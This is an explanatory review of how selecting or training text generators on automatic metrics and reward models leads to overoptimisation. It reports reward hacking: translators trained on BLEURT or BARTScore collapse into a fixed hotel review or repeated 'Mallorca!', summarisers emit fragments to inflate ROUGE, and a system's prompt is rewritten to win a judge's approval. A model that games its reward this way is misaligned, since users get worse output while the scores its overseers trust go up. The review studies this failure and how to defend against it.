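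Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings of their reranked translations, but an earlier reranking experiment did. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from an English-to-German system and reranked them with two versions of COMET-QE. Professional translators rated the results from 0 to 6. The system's ordinary beam search output averaged 4.47. The translations selected with the 2020 version of COMET-QE averaged 4.05, although that version's score had risen from 36.0 to 60.6. Those selected with the 2021 version averaged 3.44. Some of the selected translations had serious errors or were unrelated to the source sentence.

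### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

BERTScore can't rerank candidates in this way, because it needs a reference. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets round this by using the system's own samples as pseudo-references. If r₁ … rₘ are the pseudo-references and u is the metric, then:

selected summary = the yᵢ with the highest (1/m) × Σⱼ u(yᵢ, rⱼ)

"Bayes risk" is the expected loss from a choice when the right answer is uncertain. Here the unknown right answer is the human reference, and the candidate with the highest expected score has the lowest risk. The same samples often serve as both candidates and pseudo-references.

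In an invented example, a summariser writes three summaries of the Norby article:

- First: The council has decided to close a bridge.
- Second: The council has voted to close a bridge.
- Third: Mill Road bridge will shut for six weeks from 3 June while engineers replace its supports.

Suppose that BERTScore gives these similarities:

| | To the first | To the second | To the third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
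| First | – | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Second | 0.92 | – | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |

The third summary is the most useful, but it is not selected. Its quality affects the result only through its similarity to the other two, and it could be selected only if its similarity to both were above 0.92. Some versions also compare each summary with itself, which raises all three averages but does not change their order.

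The same rule offers some protection. If the third summary were about a different article, it would lose in the same way. Freitag and colleagues think this is why MBR decoding did better than reranking with COMET-QE, which scored each candidate alone. But the protection depends on errors being uncommon among the samples. If most of them wrongly say "six months", a summary that correctly says "six weeks" becomes the outlier. Kovacs and colleagues point out that a fluent falsehood will score well if it appears in many pseudo-references, particularly when the metric doesn't use the source.

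### Optimising for a reference nobody can see

MBR decoding weakens the protection that BERTScore gets from needing a human reference. If the samples resemble what a person might write, a candidate close to many of them will probably be close to the hidden reference too.

To test this, Freitag and colleagues ranked all 1,000 samples for each sentence by their BLEURT scores against a human translation. The sample chosen by MBR decoding had a median rank of 8, while the system's most probable translation had a median rank of 181. When they chose the sample closest to a second human translation, the median rank was 18. The system's own samples were therefore a better guide to which sample would score well against the first human translation than the second human translation was.

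In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) ran MBR decoding with BERTScore. A small translation model produced 256 German candidates for each English sentence, and the researchers varied the number of pseudo-references. They then scored the chosen translations against the real references with six metrics. COMET is a learned metric that uses a reference, and COMETKiwi is its reference-free version.

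| Metric | Without MBR | BERTScore with 4 pseudo-references | BERTScore with 256 pseudo-references |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 78.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| BLEU | 23.2 | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| chrF (matching runs of characters) | 50.4 | 49.7 | 51.5 |
| BLEURT | 53.8 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
| COMET | 75.1 | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| COMETKiwi | 74.1 | 72.2 | 74.0 |

With four pseudo-references, BERTScore rose while all five of the other metrics fell. Anyone measuring only BERTScore would have reported an improvement. With 256, BERTScore rose further and the other metrics mostly recovered, probably because more samples give a better idea of what a reference might contain. Choosing outputs with the real reference would have raised BERTScore to 85.1. MBR decoding achieved a little over a quarter of that gain without using the reference.

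Soetedjo and colleagues also tried the method on XSum, with candidates from a BART model trained on that dataset. Selecting by ROUGE-1 raised ROUGE-1 by 2.97 points and BERTScore by 0.66. Selecting by BERTScore lowered ROUGE-2 by 0.11. They conclude that selection overfits the chosen metric in summarisation as it does in translation. This evidence is weak because BERTScores fall within a narrow range, so a rise of 0.66 may mean as much as a rise of 2.97 in ROUGE-1. The study has no human ratings, so it cannot show whether the summaries improved.

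### What readers thought of selected summaries

*Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, does include human ratings of summaries. It notes that Suzgun and colleagues had used BERTScore for MBR decoding. The group instead chose MENLI, a metric built on models that judge whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. They hoped this would favour summaries whose facts agree, rather than those with similar wording. One version also gave a quarter of the weight to FENICE, a reference-free metric that checks a summary's claims against the source.

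For 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5. The machine summaries all came from BART.

| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART's ordinary output | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.71 |
| Selected by MBR with MENLI | 4.74 | 4.31 | 4.66 |
| Selected by MBR with MENLI, plus FENICE | 4.87 | 4.30 | 4.73 |
| Human-written reference | 4.57 | 3.32 | 3.87 |

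Selection by MENLI alone was meant to improve factuality, but workers rated the factuality of the selected summaries 0.05 lower than that of BART's ordinary output. With the added check against the source, the rating was 0.08 higher than for the ordinary output. With only 50 articles, either difference could be due to chance. The workers also ranked the summaries, and both MBR versions in the table ranked above the ordinary output. The reported agreement of 0.703 overstates how much the workers agreed, because it uses only the two who agreed most on each article.

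Selecting summaries by MENLI alone had mixed effects on their scores from FIZZ, another factuality metric. On CNN/DailyMail, the average FIZZ score across BART and two other summarisers fell from 68.4 to 60.6 when the candidates came from a beam search designed to produce variety, the method used for the human study. It rose from 39.4 to 47.3 when they came from random sampling. The effect of selection therefore depends on how the candidates were produced as well as on the metric.

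### Expert ratings of selected translations

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the outputs of MBR decoding with several metrics. A major error added 5 points and most minor errors added 1, so lower scores are better. The table gives the average score per sentence.

| Output | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no selection | 2.03 | 0.35 |
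| Selected by BLEU | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| Selected by chrF | 2.14 | 0.38 |
| Selected by YiSi | 2.45 | 0.31 |
| Selected by BLEURT | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Human translation | 0.39 | 0.45 |

BLEURT did best in both directions, and its improvement for English to German was statistically significant. YiSi is the metric most similar to BERTScore because it also matches contextual embeddings and does not learn from human ratings. For English to German, selection by YiSi raised the YiSi score from 85.3 to 86.0, but the translators found more errors. For German to English, they found slightly fewer. These mixed results are the closest evidence on how people would rate text selected by BERTScore.

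Metrics that reward overlap tend to select common wording, because it is most likely to match any given reference. The German translations selected by YiSi had an average log-probability of −11.4, almost the same as for beam search (−11.5). The average was −24.4 for BLEURT's selections and −38.0 for a human translation. The two bland Norby summaries won for a similar reason.

Even BLEURT's benefit depended on having a good generator. With a smaller translation model, selecting outputs by BLEURT raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but the translators' ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55 out of 6. With the larger model, the ratings rose from 4.47 to 4.67. The BLEURT score rose in both cases, and the smaller model's result is an example of overoptimisation without any training.

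In tests by Kovacs and colleagues with Gemini 1.0 Pro, selecting outputs by a single metric also improved some automatic scores but did not generally improve human ratings. Selecting by MetricX, a learned metric, improved the MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66 (lower is better). The score on XCOMET-XXL, a large metric from the COMET family, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, but chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3.

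Selection probably favours common wording and passes on a metric's errors in summarisation too, though the size of the effect may differ. Correct translations of a sentence all have the same meaning, but two good summaries of a text may include different facts. A useful detail that few of the samples mention will therefore lower a summary's average similarity to them.

### Wrong numbers and names

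Selection can also reveal a metric's weaknesses. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used it to look for bad translations that COMET scores highly. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names in translations from English to German and from German to English. Further training on synthetic examples did not fully remove the problem.

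BERTScore has a similar weakness, as the tests with financial sentences and the example of June and July showed. If some samples have the wrong month, that error may lower their scores less than a few unusual but harmless words lower the scores of the others. MBR decoding with BERTScore could then choose a false summary even when most of the samples have the right date.

### Combining several metrics

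Kovacs and colleagues had more success with ensembles, which select using several metrics at once. In the best version, each metric ranks the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127, and the program keeps the candidate with the lowest average rank. If one metric ranks a candidate 0 and another ranks it 90, its average is 45, so it loses to a candidate that both rank 10. Using ranks also avoids the need to put the metrics on a common scale.

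Raters marked errors in 400 translated passages for each of six language pairs. Translations selected by an ensemble that included both learned metrics and metrics that count matching text had significantly fewer errors than Gemini's ordinary output. The ensemble was the best system tested in five of the six pairs.

One Chinese sentence shows how combining metrics can help. It says that a seller has not yet shipped an item but can do so in the afternoon. Selecting with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL gave a translation that says the seller doesn't have the item in stock, which the rater counted as a serious error. COMET22 and CometKiwi23-XXL scored that translation below Gemini's ordinary one. Selecting with an ensemble of all the metrics gave a translation with no errors of meaning.

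Combining closely related metrics offers less protection. When Kovacs and colleagues narrowed the candidates with MetricX-QE and then selected with MetricX, chrF was 50.7, almost as low as with MetricX alone.

Soetedjo and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting while using only one metric. MBR decoding produces a table of scores, with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference. Their method uses singular value decomposition to split this table into patterns ordered by strength, keeps only the strongest few and selects a candidate from the simplified table. For German to English with BERTScore and 256 pseudo-references, keeping one pattern lowered BERTScore by 0.02 and raised the other five metrics by 0.25 to 0.51. The gains were smaller for English to German. The method may remove erratic scores, but a bias that affects nearly every comparison, such as one towards common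 wording, could be part of the strongest pattern and remain.

### How to grade selected outputs

The metric used to select a set of summaries should not also be used to grade them. In the tests by Kovacs and colleagues, every metric gave its best score to the outputs selected with it. A held-out metric is a better check, but only if its errors are different. Metrics that use similar embeddings or are trained on similar human ratings may overrate the same summaries. For example, MoverScore would be a poor check on summaries selected with BERTScore because both metrics compare BERT's embeddings.

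A metric with a different name or developer may still be too similar to the one used for selection to provide an independent check. Raters judged translations selected by MetricX-QE to be worse than Gemini's ordinary output, but XCOMET-XXL scored them higher (84.4 against 82.3), while BLEURT and chrF scored them lower. Such disagreement is a good reason to read the outputs.

A fall in a held-out metric doesn't prove that the outputs got worse, though. When Freitag and colleagues selected German translations with BLEURT, BLEU fell from 34.3 to 25.4 while translators found fewer errors, because the better translations used less predictable words. ROUGE could similarly penalise a good summary for rewording its source.

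A reasonable check on summaries selected by BERTScore would combine ROUGE with a metric from another model family that compares each summary with its source. People should then compare the selected summaries with the system's ordinary ones, seeing the article but not knowing which summaries are which. Kovacs and colleagues had the same person rate every translation of a given passage so that a strict or lenient rater could not bias the comparison, and the same precaution would work for summaries.

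## What happens when summarisers are trained on the score

Selecting summaries by score leaves the summariser unchanged, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs will seldom be among the candidates. Training on the score makes summaries similar to the high-scoring ones more likely, so a rare fault that scores well can become the normal output.

### How a score becomes a reward

In ordinary training, a summariser gets an article with its human-written summary and learns to give each word of that summary a higher probability. In reinforcement learning, the summariser writes its own summary, a program scores it, and training adjusts the model according to that score, called the reward. Any program that returns a number can supply the reward.

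Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used a simple version. For each article x, the model writes one summary by drawing words at random according to their probabilities (y) and another by always taking the most probable word (ŷ). If r is the reward, training reduces this loss:

loss = [r(ŷ) − r(y)] × log p(y | x)

Suppose the random summary scores 0.45 and the other scores 0.40. The bracket is then −0.05, so training lowers the loss by making the random summary more probable. If the random summary had scored 0.35, the bracket would be +0.05 and training would make it less probable.

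BERTScore and ROUGE can be used as rewards because the training articles come with reference summaries. The summariser has no reference for a new article, but it can learn what kind of text tends to score well against references.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Nothing in a reward based on the score alone keeps the text readable if unreadable text scores well. A common remedy is to start from a competent summariser and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. If π₀(y) is the probability the starting model gives to summary y, π(y) the probability under the new model and s(y) the score, the quantity to maximise is:

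objective = Σ π(y) × s(y) − β × Σ π(y) × log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the old one, and β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

The best possible π has a simple form. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(s(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = β × log [π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β × log Z. If we put this into the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves:

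objective = β × log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore the starting distribution multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

Because the score is in an exponent, a high score can outweigh a tiny starting probability. In an invented example, a summariser produces ordinary summaries, somewhat better ones and, once in a thousand outputs, a summary that exploits the metric and scores far higher than it should.

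| | Score | Share at the start | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.60 | 89.9% | 83% | 4% |
| Better summaries | 0.65 | 10% | 15% | 2% |
| Exploit | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2% | 94% |
| Average score | | 0.605 | 0.613 | 0.883 |

At β = 0.1, the likelihood of the better summaries relative to ordinary ones rises by a factor of 1.65, and that of the exploit rises by a factor of 20. At β = 0.03, the factors are 5.3 and about 22,000. The better summaries' share peaks at 18% when β is about 0.058, and the exploit already accounts for 14% at that point.

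Average quality can fall even as the better summaries become more common. Suppose readers rate the ordinary summaries 0.60, the better ones 0.65 and the exploit 0. Average quality then drops from 0.604 to 0.596 at β = 0.1, while the average score rises. If the exploit were a tolerable summary that readers rated 0.50, average quality would rise very slightly.

The trained summariser's divergence from the starting model is 0.05 with a penalty of β = 0.1 and 6.3 with β = 0.03. Picking the best of 128 samples produces a divergence of at most 3.86, so training with a weak penalty can move a summariser further from the starting model than picking the best of 128 samples does.

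If the score is BARTScore, exp(s/β) is the probability BART assigns to the summary, raised to the power 1/(mβ), where m is the number of tokens in the summary. The optimum is then a product of two models' probabilities, and BART's probability has more influence on it as β shrinks.

A real training run only approximates this optimum. It cannot reinforce an exploit that it never samples, and it may stop long before the shares settle. But in a run of 100,000 sampled summaries, the exploit in the example would appear about 100 times.

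### ROUGE as the reward

SummEval's scores for Fast-abs-rl gave some reason to think that training on ROUGE may harm coherence, but the systems it compared differed in many other ways. Paulus and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on CNN/DailyMail. They trained a summariser on human-written summaries, then continued training it in two ways, once with ROUGE-L as the only reward and once with a mixture of that reward and the original training. Five crowd workers rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

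| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores was the one readers liked least. Its summaries were less readable, which is unsurprising because ROUGE hardly measures readability. They were also less relevant, even though overlap with a reference is supposed to capture relevance.

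One of its summaries, of an article about a Formula One race, starts with two good sentences and ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the ordinary model's summary and 44 for the mixture's. Each fragment can add a few more words that match the reference, and ROUGE doesn't penalise unfinished sentences. When the team tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

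The mixture gained less on ROUGE and was better than the ordinary model on both human ratings. These models were small by present standards, and the effect may not be the same size in a summariser built on a large language model. A later paper, *RewardsOfSum* (2021), concludes that using ROUGE as a reward does not easily lead to better performance, and proposes trying BERTScore next.

### BERTScore as the reward

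In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) had already replaced ROUGE-L with BERTScore's F1, without idf weights, in the same kind of training. The results below are for CNN/DailyMail. The last column gives the share of five-word runs in the summaries that were repeats, which the paper reports for three of the five models.

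| Training | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8 | 29.5 | – |
| ROUGE reward only | 60.1 | 33.9 | – |
| ROUGE reward with ordinary training | 61.4 | 33.1 | 66.8% |
| BERTScore reward only | 66.9 | 31.0 | 22.0% |
| BERTScore and ROUGE rewards | 65.0 | 33.6 | 50.4% |

Training on ROUGE lowered BERTScore, but training on BERTScore also raised ROUGE-L, as one would hope if the summaries had really improved. Crowd workers compared 500 pairs of summaries from the BERTScore model and the model trained on ROUGE with ordinary training. On CNN/DailyMail, they found the BERTScore model's summary more relevant in 48.7% of cases and less relevant in 38.5%. They found it more fluent in 54.0% and less fluent in 31.7%. They also preferred the BERTScore model on both measures on Gigaword, a collection of news sentences with one-line summaries.

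People preferred summaries from the model trained on BERTScore to those from the model trained on ROUGE. They did not compare either with summaries from the model before reinforcement learning, so the ratings don't show that BERTScore training improved the summariser. The ROUGE-trained model was also a weak baseline. Two thirds of its five-word sequences were repeats, partly because Li and colleagues had switched off a rule, used by Paulus and colleagues, that stops a summariser from writing the same three-word sequence twice. That repetition may explain much of why people rated the BERTScore-trained model's summaries as more fluent.

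One of the paper's examples shows a fault that further training might have made worse. An article reports that European finance ministers urged Swedes to vote for adopting the euro. A summary ending "vote yes to euro" scored 96.6. Repeating the last word ("euro euro") lowered the score to 95.1, while a correct version ending "vote yes to adopting euro" scored 90.4. Adding "adopting" lowered the score about four times as much as repeating "euro", because "adopting" has no close counterpart in the reference, whereas the second "euro" can match the same word as the first. Overall, though, the model trained on BERTScore repeated itself less than the one trained on ROUGE, so this kind of repetition did not become common.

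### The same output for every input

The clearest example of collapse comes from machine translation. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained translation models in six language directions, then trained them further to optimise one metric at a time. For each sentence, this further training took 12 candidate translations from beam search and shifted probability towards those with better scores. There was no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so β was in effect zero.

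The table shows what happened in English-to-German translation when each metric reached its highest value. A fall of more than 100% means the score went from positive to negative.

| Metric used in training | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% |

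The translation model trained on BLEURT learned to output a clumsy German hotel review, praising the location and the helpful staff, for almost any input. Two versions of the review, differing by one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test outputs. The review scores 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference is "123" and 0.90 when the reference is "a".

The German-to-English translator trained on BARTScore often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. The study has no human ratings, but readers don't need them to judge these outputs.

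The BARTScore case matters because training produced a text that scores fairly well against any reference, even though the German-to-English runs used a reference. Those runs used the average of BARTScore's two reference-based directions, with the model trained on CNN/DailyMail.

The formula suggests how this can happen. In the reference-to-candidate direction, enough repetition raises the average whatever the reference contains, as it did in the damage tests. In the other direction, BART has to predict the reference from a useless input. This lowers the score, but only to a limited extent, because BART can still predict much of an English sentence from the sentence's earlier words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest translation scores −2.0 in both directions, while the repeated word scores −0.3 in one and −3.4 in the other. Averaged over the two directions, the repeated word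 scores −1.85, which is higher than the honest translation's −2.0.

Yan and colleagues also trained a translator on the candidate-to-reference direction alone. It learned universal suffixes, strings it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. This fits the fact that this direction never scores the output's own tokens.

The translator must be likely to produce a high-scoring text before training can reinforce it. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the English–German translators' training data, which would make such sentences easy to generate. They suspect that BLEURT's training data have the same imbalance. For BARTScore, they blame the method more than the data, because a generator gives high scores to text that is easy to generate. Once all 12 candidates for a sentence contain the exploit, the program has no genuine translation to compare them with. This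 would make the collapse hard to reverse, though the paper does not test it.

Training on BARTScore did not always cause a complete collapse. From Finnish to English, BARTScore rose by only 1.2% and BLEU fell by 8%. Training on BERTScore never caused a complete collapse, but it also raised BERTScore by less than 1% in every translation direction. BERTScore peaked within 300 steps, while BARTScore kept rising for up to 1,950. BERTScore's matching seems harder to exploit with a fixed text, because a token gets a high similarity only if the reference contains something like it.

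### Rewards learned from human preferences

One response to bad metrics is to train a better one from human choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this at OpenAI with posts from the website Reddit. People read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. A language model then learned to give each summary a number r that predicts these choices, by reducing this loss:

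loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Here σ turns the difference between two summaries' scores into a probability. If the preferred summary scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that a person would choose it is 73%. A model trained this way is called a reward model, and it needs no reference summary.

Stiennon and colleagues then trained the summariser to maximise r, with the penalty for diverging from its starting model. They included the penalty to discourage the summariser from always writing the same thing and to keep its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

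People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the reward model's score to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger with only ordinary training, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from length, since the models trained on the score wrote longer summaries, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length. People also preferred summaries optimised for the reward model to summaries optimised for ROUGE.

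The result is evidence that training on a score doesn't always damage summaries, but this score was developed with a good deal of care. The team trained its labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and compared their choices with its own, finding 77% agreement. The reward model had also learned from summaries by the systems it would later train, whereas BARTScore's evaluator model had learned from news bullet points.

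### Where quality peaks

A reward model is still a model with errors, and further training eventually finds them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how this happens. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so a separate "gold" reward model stood in for people, and the training used a less accurate proxy. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in the gold score follows this curve closely:

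R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on factors such as the size of the proxy and how much data it learned from. The curve rises from zero, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at a distance of 2.7 and returns to zero at 7.4.

The distance at which the summariser falls back to its starting quality is always 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, so the divergence, which is the square of the distance, is 7.4 times as large. Over the long stretch between those points, the summariser is past its best but still better than when it started. Comparing the finished model with the starting one can therefore show an improvement and miss the overoptimisation.

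A more capable summariser gives little protection. In the same experiments, larger models gained less from the training, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as large as for smaller models, and their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence from the starting model. Selecting the highest-scoring sample produced a similar pattern, but it improved and then overoptimised at a smaller divergence than reinforcement learning did.

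Many teams now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the summariser on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. At the optimum derived above, the score equals β × log [π*(y) / π₀(y)] plus a constant for each article. DPO can therefore use this expression as an implied reward and train the summariser to give preferred outputs a higher reward than rejected ones.

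Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences, with half the error of a simple quadratic. A correction that discouraged long outputs changed the results but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

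Both papers measure quality with a gold model, so the peaks they report are peaks in that model's scores. If the gold model shares an error with the proxy, actual quality starts to fall before the reported peak.

### Recent training with BERTScore and with a judge

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) used BERTScore as the only signal in DPO, though for a task other than summarisation. A language model read a short text, and a second model had to reconstruct the text from the first model's activations, the numbers inside the network. The second model wrote eight versions of each text. The version with the highest BERTScore became the preferred example, and the one with the lowest became the rejected example.

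To measure how much of the original text's content survived in the reconstruction, Qwen3-32B answered one question about the text's gist and one about a detail, using only the reconstruction. It then graded its own answers against the original.

| Reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail | Highly repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.8% |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 | 0.0% |
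| Gist score | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 3.1% |
| Detail score | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 1.5% |

Training on BERTScore did not raise BERTScore, and the summaries captured both gist and detail slightly less well. If the model had been gaming the metric, BERTScore would have risen as quality fell, so the signal seems instead to have been too weak for the model to learn from. This may be because the starting model had already learned to reproduce the original text word by word, which is close to what BERTScore rewards. Yan and colleagues saw a similar result in translation, where their models gained less than 1%.

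The model learned far more from the judge-based rewards. Training on gist also improved detail, and training on detail improved gist. This suggests a real gain in content, although the same model supplied the rewards and graded the results. BERTScore fell in both cases, so using it to check these runs would have suggested that the summaries were getting worse, which may well have been wrong.

Over four rounds of training with a reward that combined gist, detail and the matching of names and numbers, the average of the gist and detail scores rose from 0.389 to 0.624. But the share of highly repetitive outputs also rose, from 1.5% to 36.6%, and the average length increased from 29 words to 48.

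Zhao and colleagues tested another version of the system on unfamiliar text. As scored by GPT-4.1-mini, a model from another developer, the trained system identified the intent of harmful requests better than before (0.77 against 0.64). They also used simple rules to check the patient's age and sex in one-sentence summaries of patient notes. Accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.27 on age and from 0.96 to 0.70 on sex, and 0.70 is what the question-answering model achieves with no text. The reward carried little information about such facts.

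A judge's bias towards certain words can also raise a system's scores without any change to the model's parameters. Wahi reports a case in which someone rewrote a system's instructions to use the words its judge favoured. The share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

### What metrics and reward models have in common

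BERTScore and BARTScore were designed as metrics, and Stiennon and colleagues trained their model as a reward model, but all three score a text in a way meant to agree with human judgement. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the research fields of metrics and reward models study the same problem under different names and repeat each other's mistakes. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other.

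The split between metrics and reward models is fairly recent. The first rewards for text generation were metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, and researchers soon noticed that training on them produced disfluent text. Gehrmann says that metrics based on meaning considerably reduced this problem. The comparison by Li and colleagues supports this, but the results for BARTScore and BLEURT in translation do not. Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward model with ROUGE but not with the newer metrics, and much of the later work on reward models also omitted that comparison.

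Gehrmann ran two small tests of what each field could learn from the other. The first tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark designed for reward models. It chose the better of two similar translations into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For translations into English, it chose correctly only 59% of the time from both German and Chinese, while GPT-4o scored 71% and 77% respectively. The paper's claim that metrics can outperform reward models therefore rests on a six-point lead on translations into Chinese.

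The other test, which is closer to summarisation, had several large language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether summaries in several languages were supported by their articles. None correlated with human judgements above 0.50, while an older model trained on ratings from the same dataset reached 0.59. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for two human raters. They probably rely on some of the same cues, so a summariser trained to score well with one would probably score well with the other.

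A metric used as a reward, unlike one used only for evaluation, must also give low scores to bad texts that no system writes yet. Checking a metric against human ratings of ordinary translations would not have revealed how it scores "Mallorca!" repeated 20 times.

### How well the defences work

The evidence for a KL penalty is weaker than its wide use suggests. Stiennon and colleagues used one and got good summaries, but their method was careful in so many other ways that it is unclear how much the penalty contributed. In the 2022 experiments on overoptimisation, a penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty limits how far training goes, and stopping earlier would apparently have worked as well.

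Mixing in ordinary training on human-written text has better support. In Paulus and colleagues' study, human raters found summaries from a model trained this way far more readable than those from a model trained on the reward alone. When Yan and colleagues gave ordinary training 40% or 60% of the weight in their BLEURT runs, the collapse disappeared and COMET scores improved. This method pulls the model towards human writing rather than towards its own earlier output, as a KL penalty does. It therefore helps only if the human writing is good, which is doubtful for CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries.

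**Combined rewards.** Yan and colleagues also trained on BLEURT and BERTScore together. With BLEURT alone, the outputs for 3,003 inputs were about as varied as 96 equally common sentences. With both, practically every output was different, as in the human translations. The hotel review scores well on BLEURT but has few words that match a given reference, so BERTScore cancels the advantage. Both metrics come from the BERT family, but this mattered little because they use the model differently.

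Combining rewards has had mixed results for summaries. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined ROUGE with two other rewards, one for important words and one for statements that follow from the reference. People rated its summaries as more relevant and more readable than those of an earlier summariser. However, that summariser was trained without any reward, so the ratings don't show that three rewards are better than one. When Li and colleagues added ROUGE to BERTScore, repetition rose from 22% to 50%. A second reward helps when it penalises the outputs that exploit the first, but it can make summaries worse if it introduces a new exploit.

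Zhao and colleagues tried to filter out a known fault, repetition, by never using a highly repetitive output as a preferred example. Such outputs still grew to more than a third of the total. Perhaps the training favoured texts with repetition just below the filter's limit, and the model's repetition then rose above it.

If quality rises and then falls during training, training should stop at the peak, but finding the peak takes an independent measure. Zhao and colleagues chose their stopping point by scoring outputs on a separate set of texts with the same judge that supplied the reward, and 36.6% of the chosen version's outputs were highly repetitive. Using new texts guards against memorising the training examples but doesn't correct the judge's errors. A metric not used in training is better, and human ratings are better still. None of these studies tested stopping on human ratings, so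 the case for it is inferred from the rise and fall in quality. People would have to rate outputs at several points during training, because a model well past its peak can still look better than the starting model.

**Refreshed evaluators.** Developers can also repair the evaluator as the summariser changes. The procedure of Stiennon and colleagues allows for this. People compare summaries from the current model, then developers retrain the reward model on all the comparisons so far and train the summariser on the new version. Human readers will then see any exploit that has become common and can reject it. The idea is sound, but the team changed its procedure along the way and reports no comparison with a reward model that was never updated. Wahi adds that the summariser will adapt to the repaired evaluator too. BERTScore and BARTScore are fixed once downloaded, and repairing either would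 require new human ratings of the outputs that fooled it.
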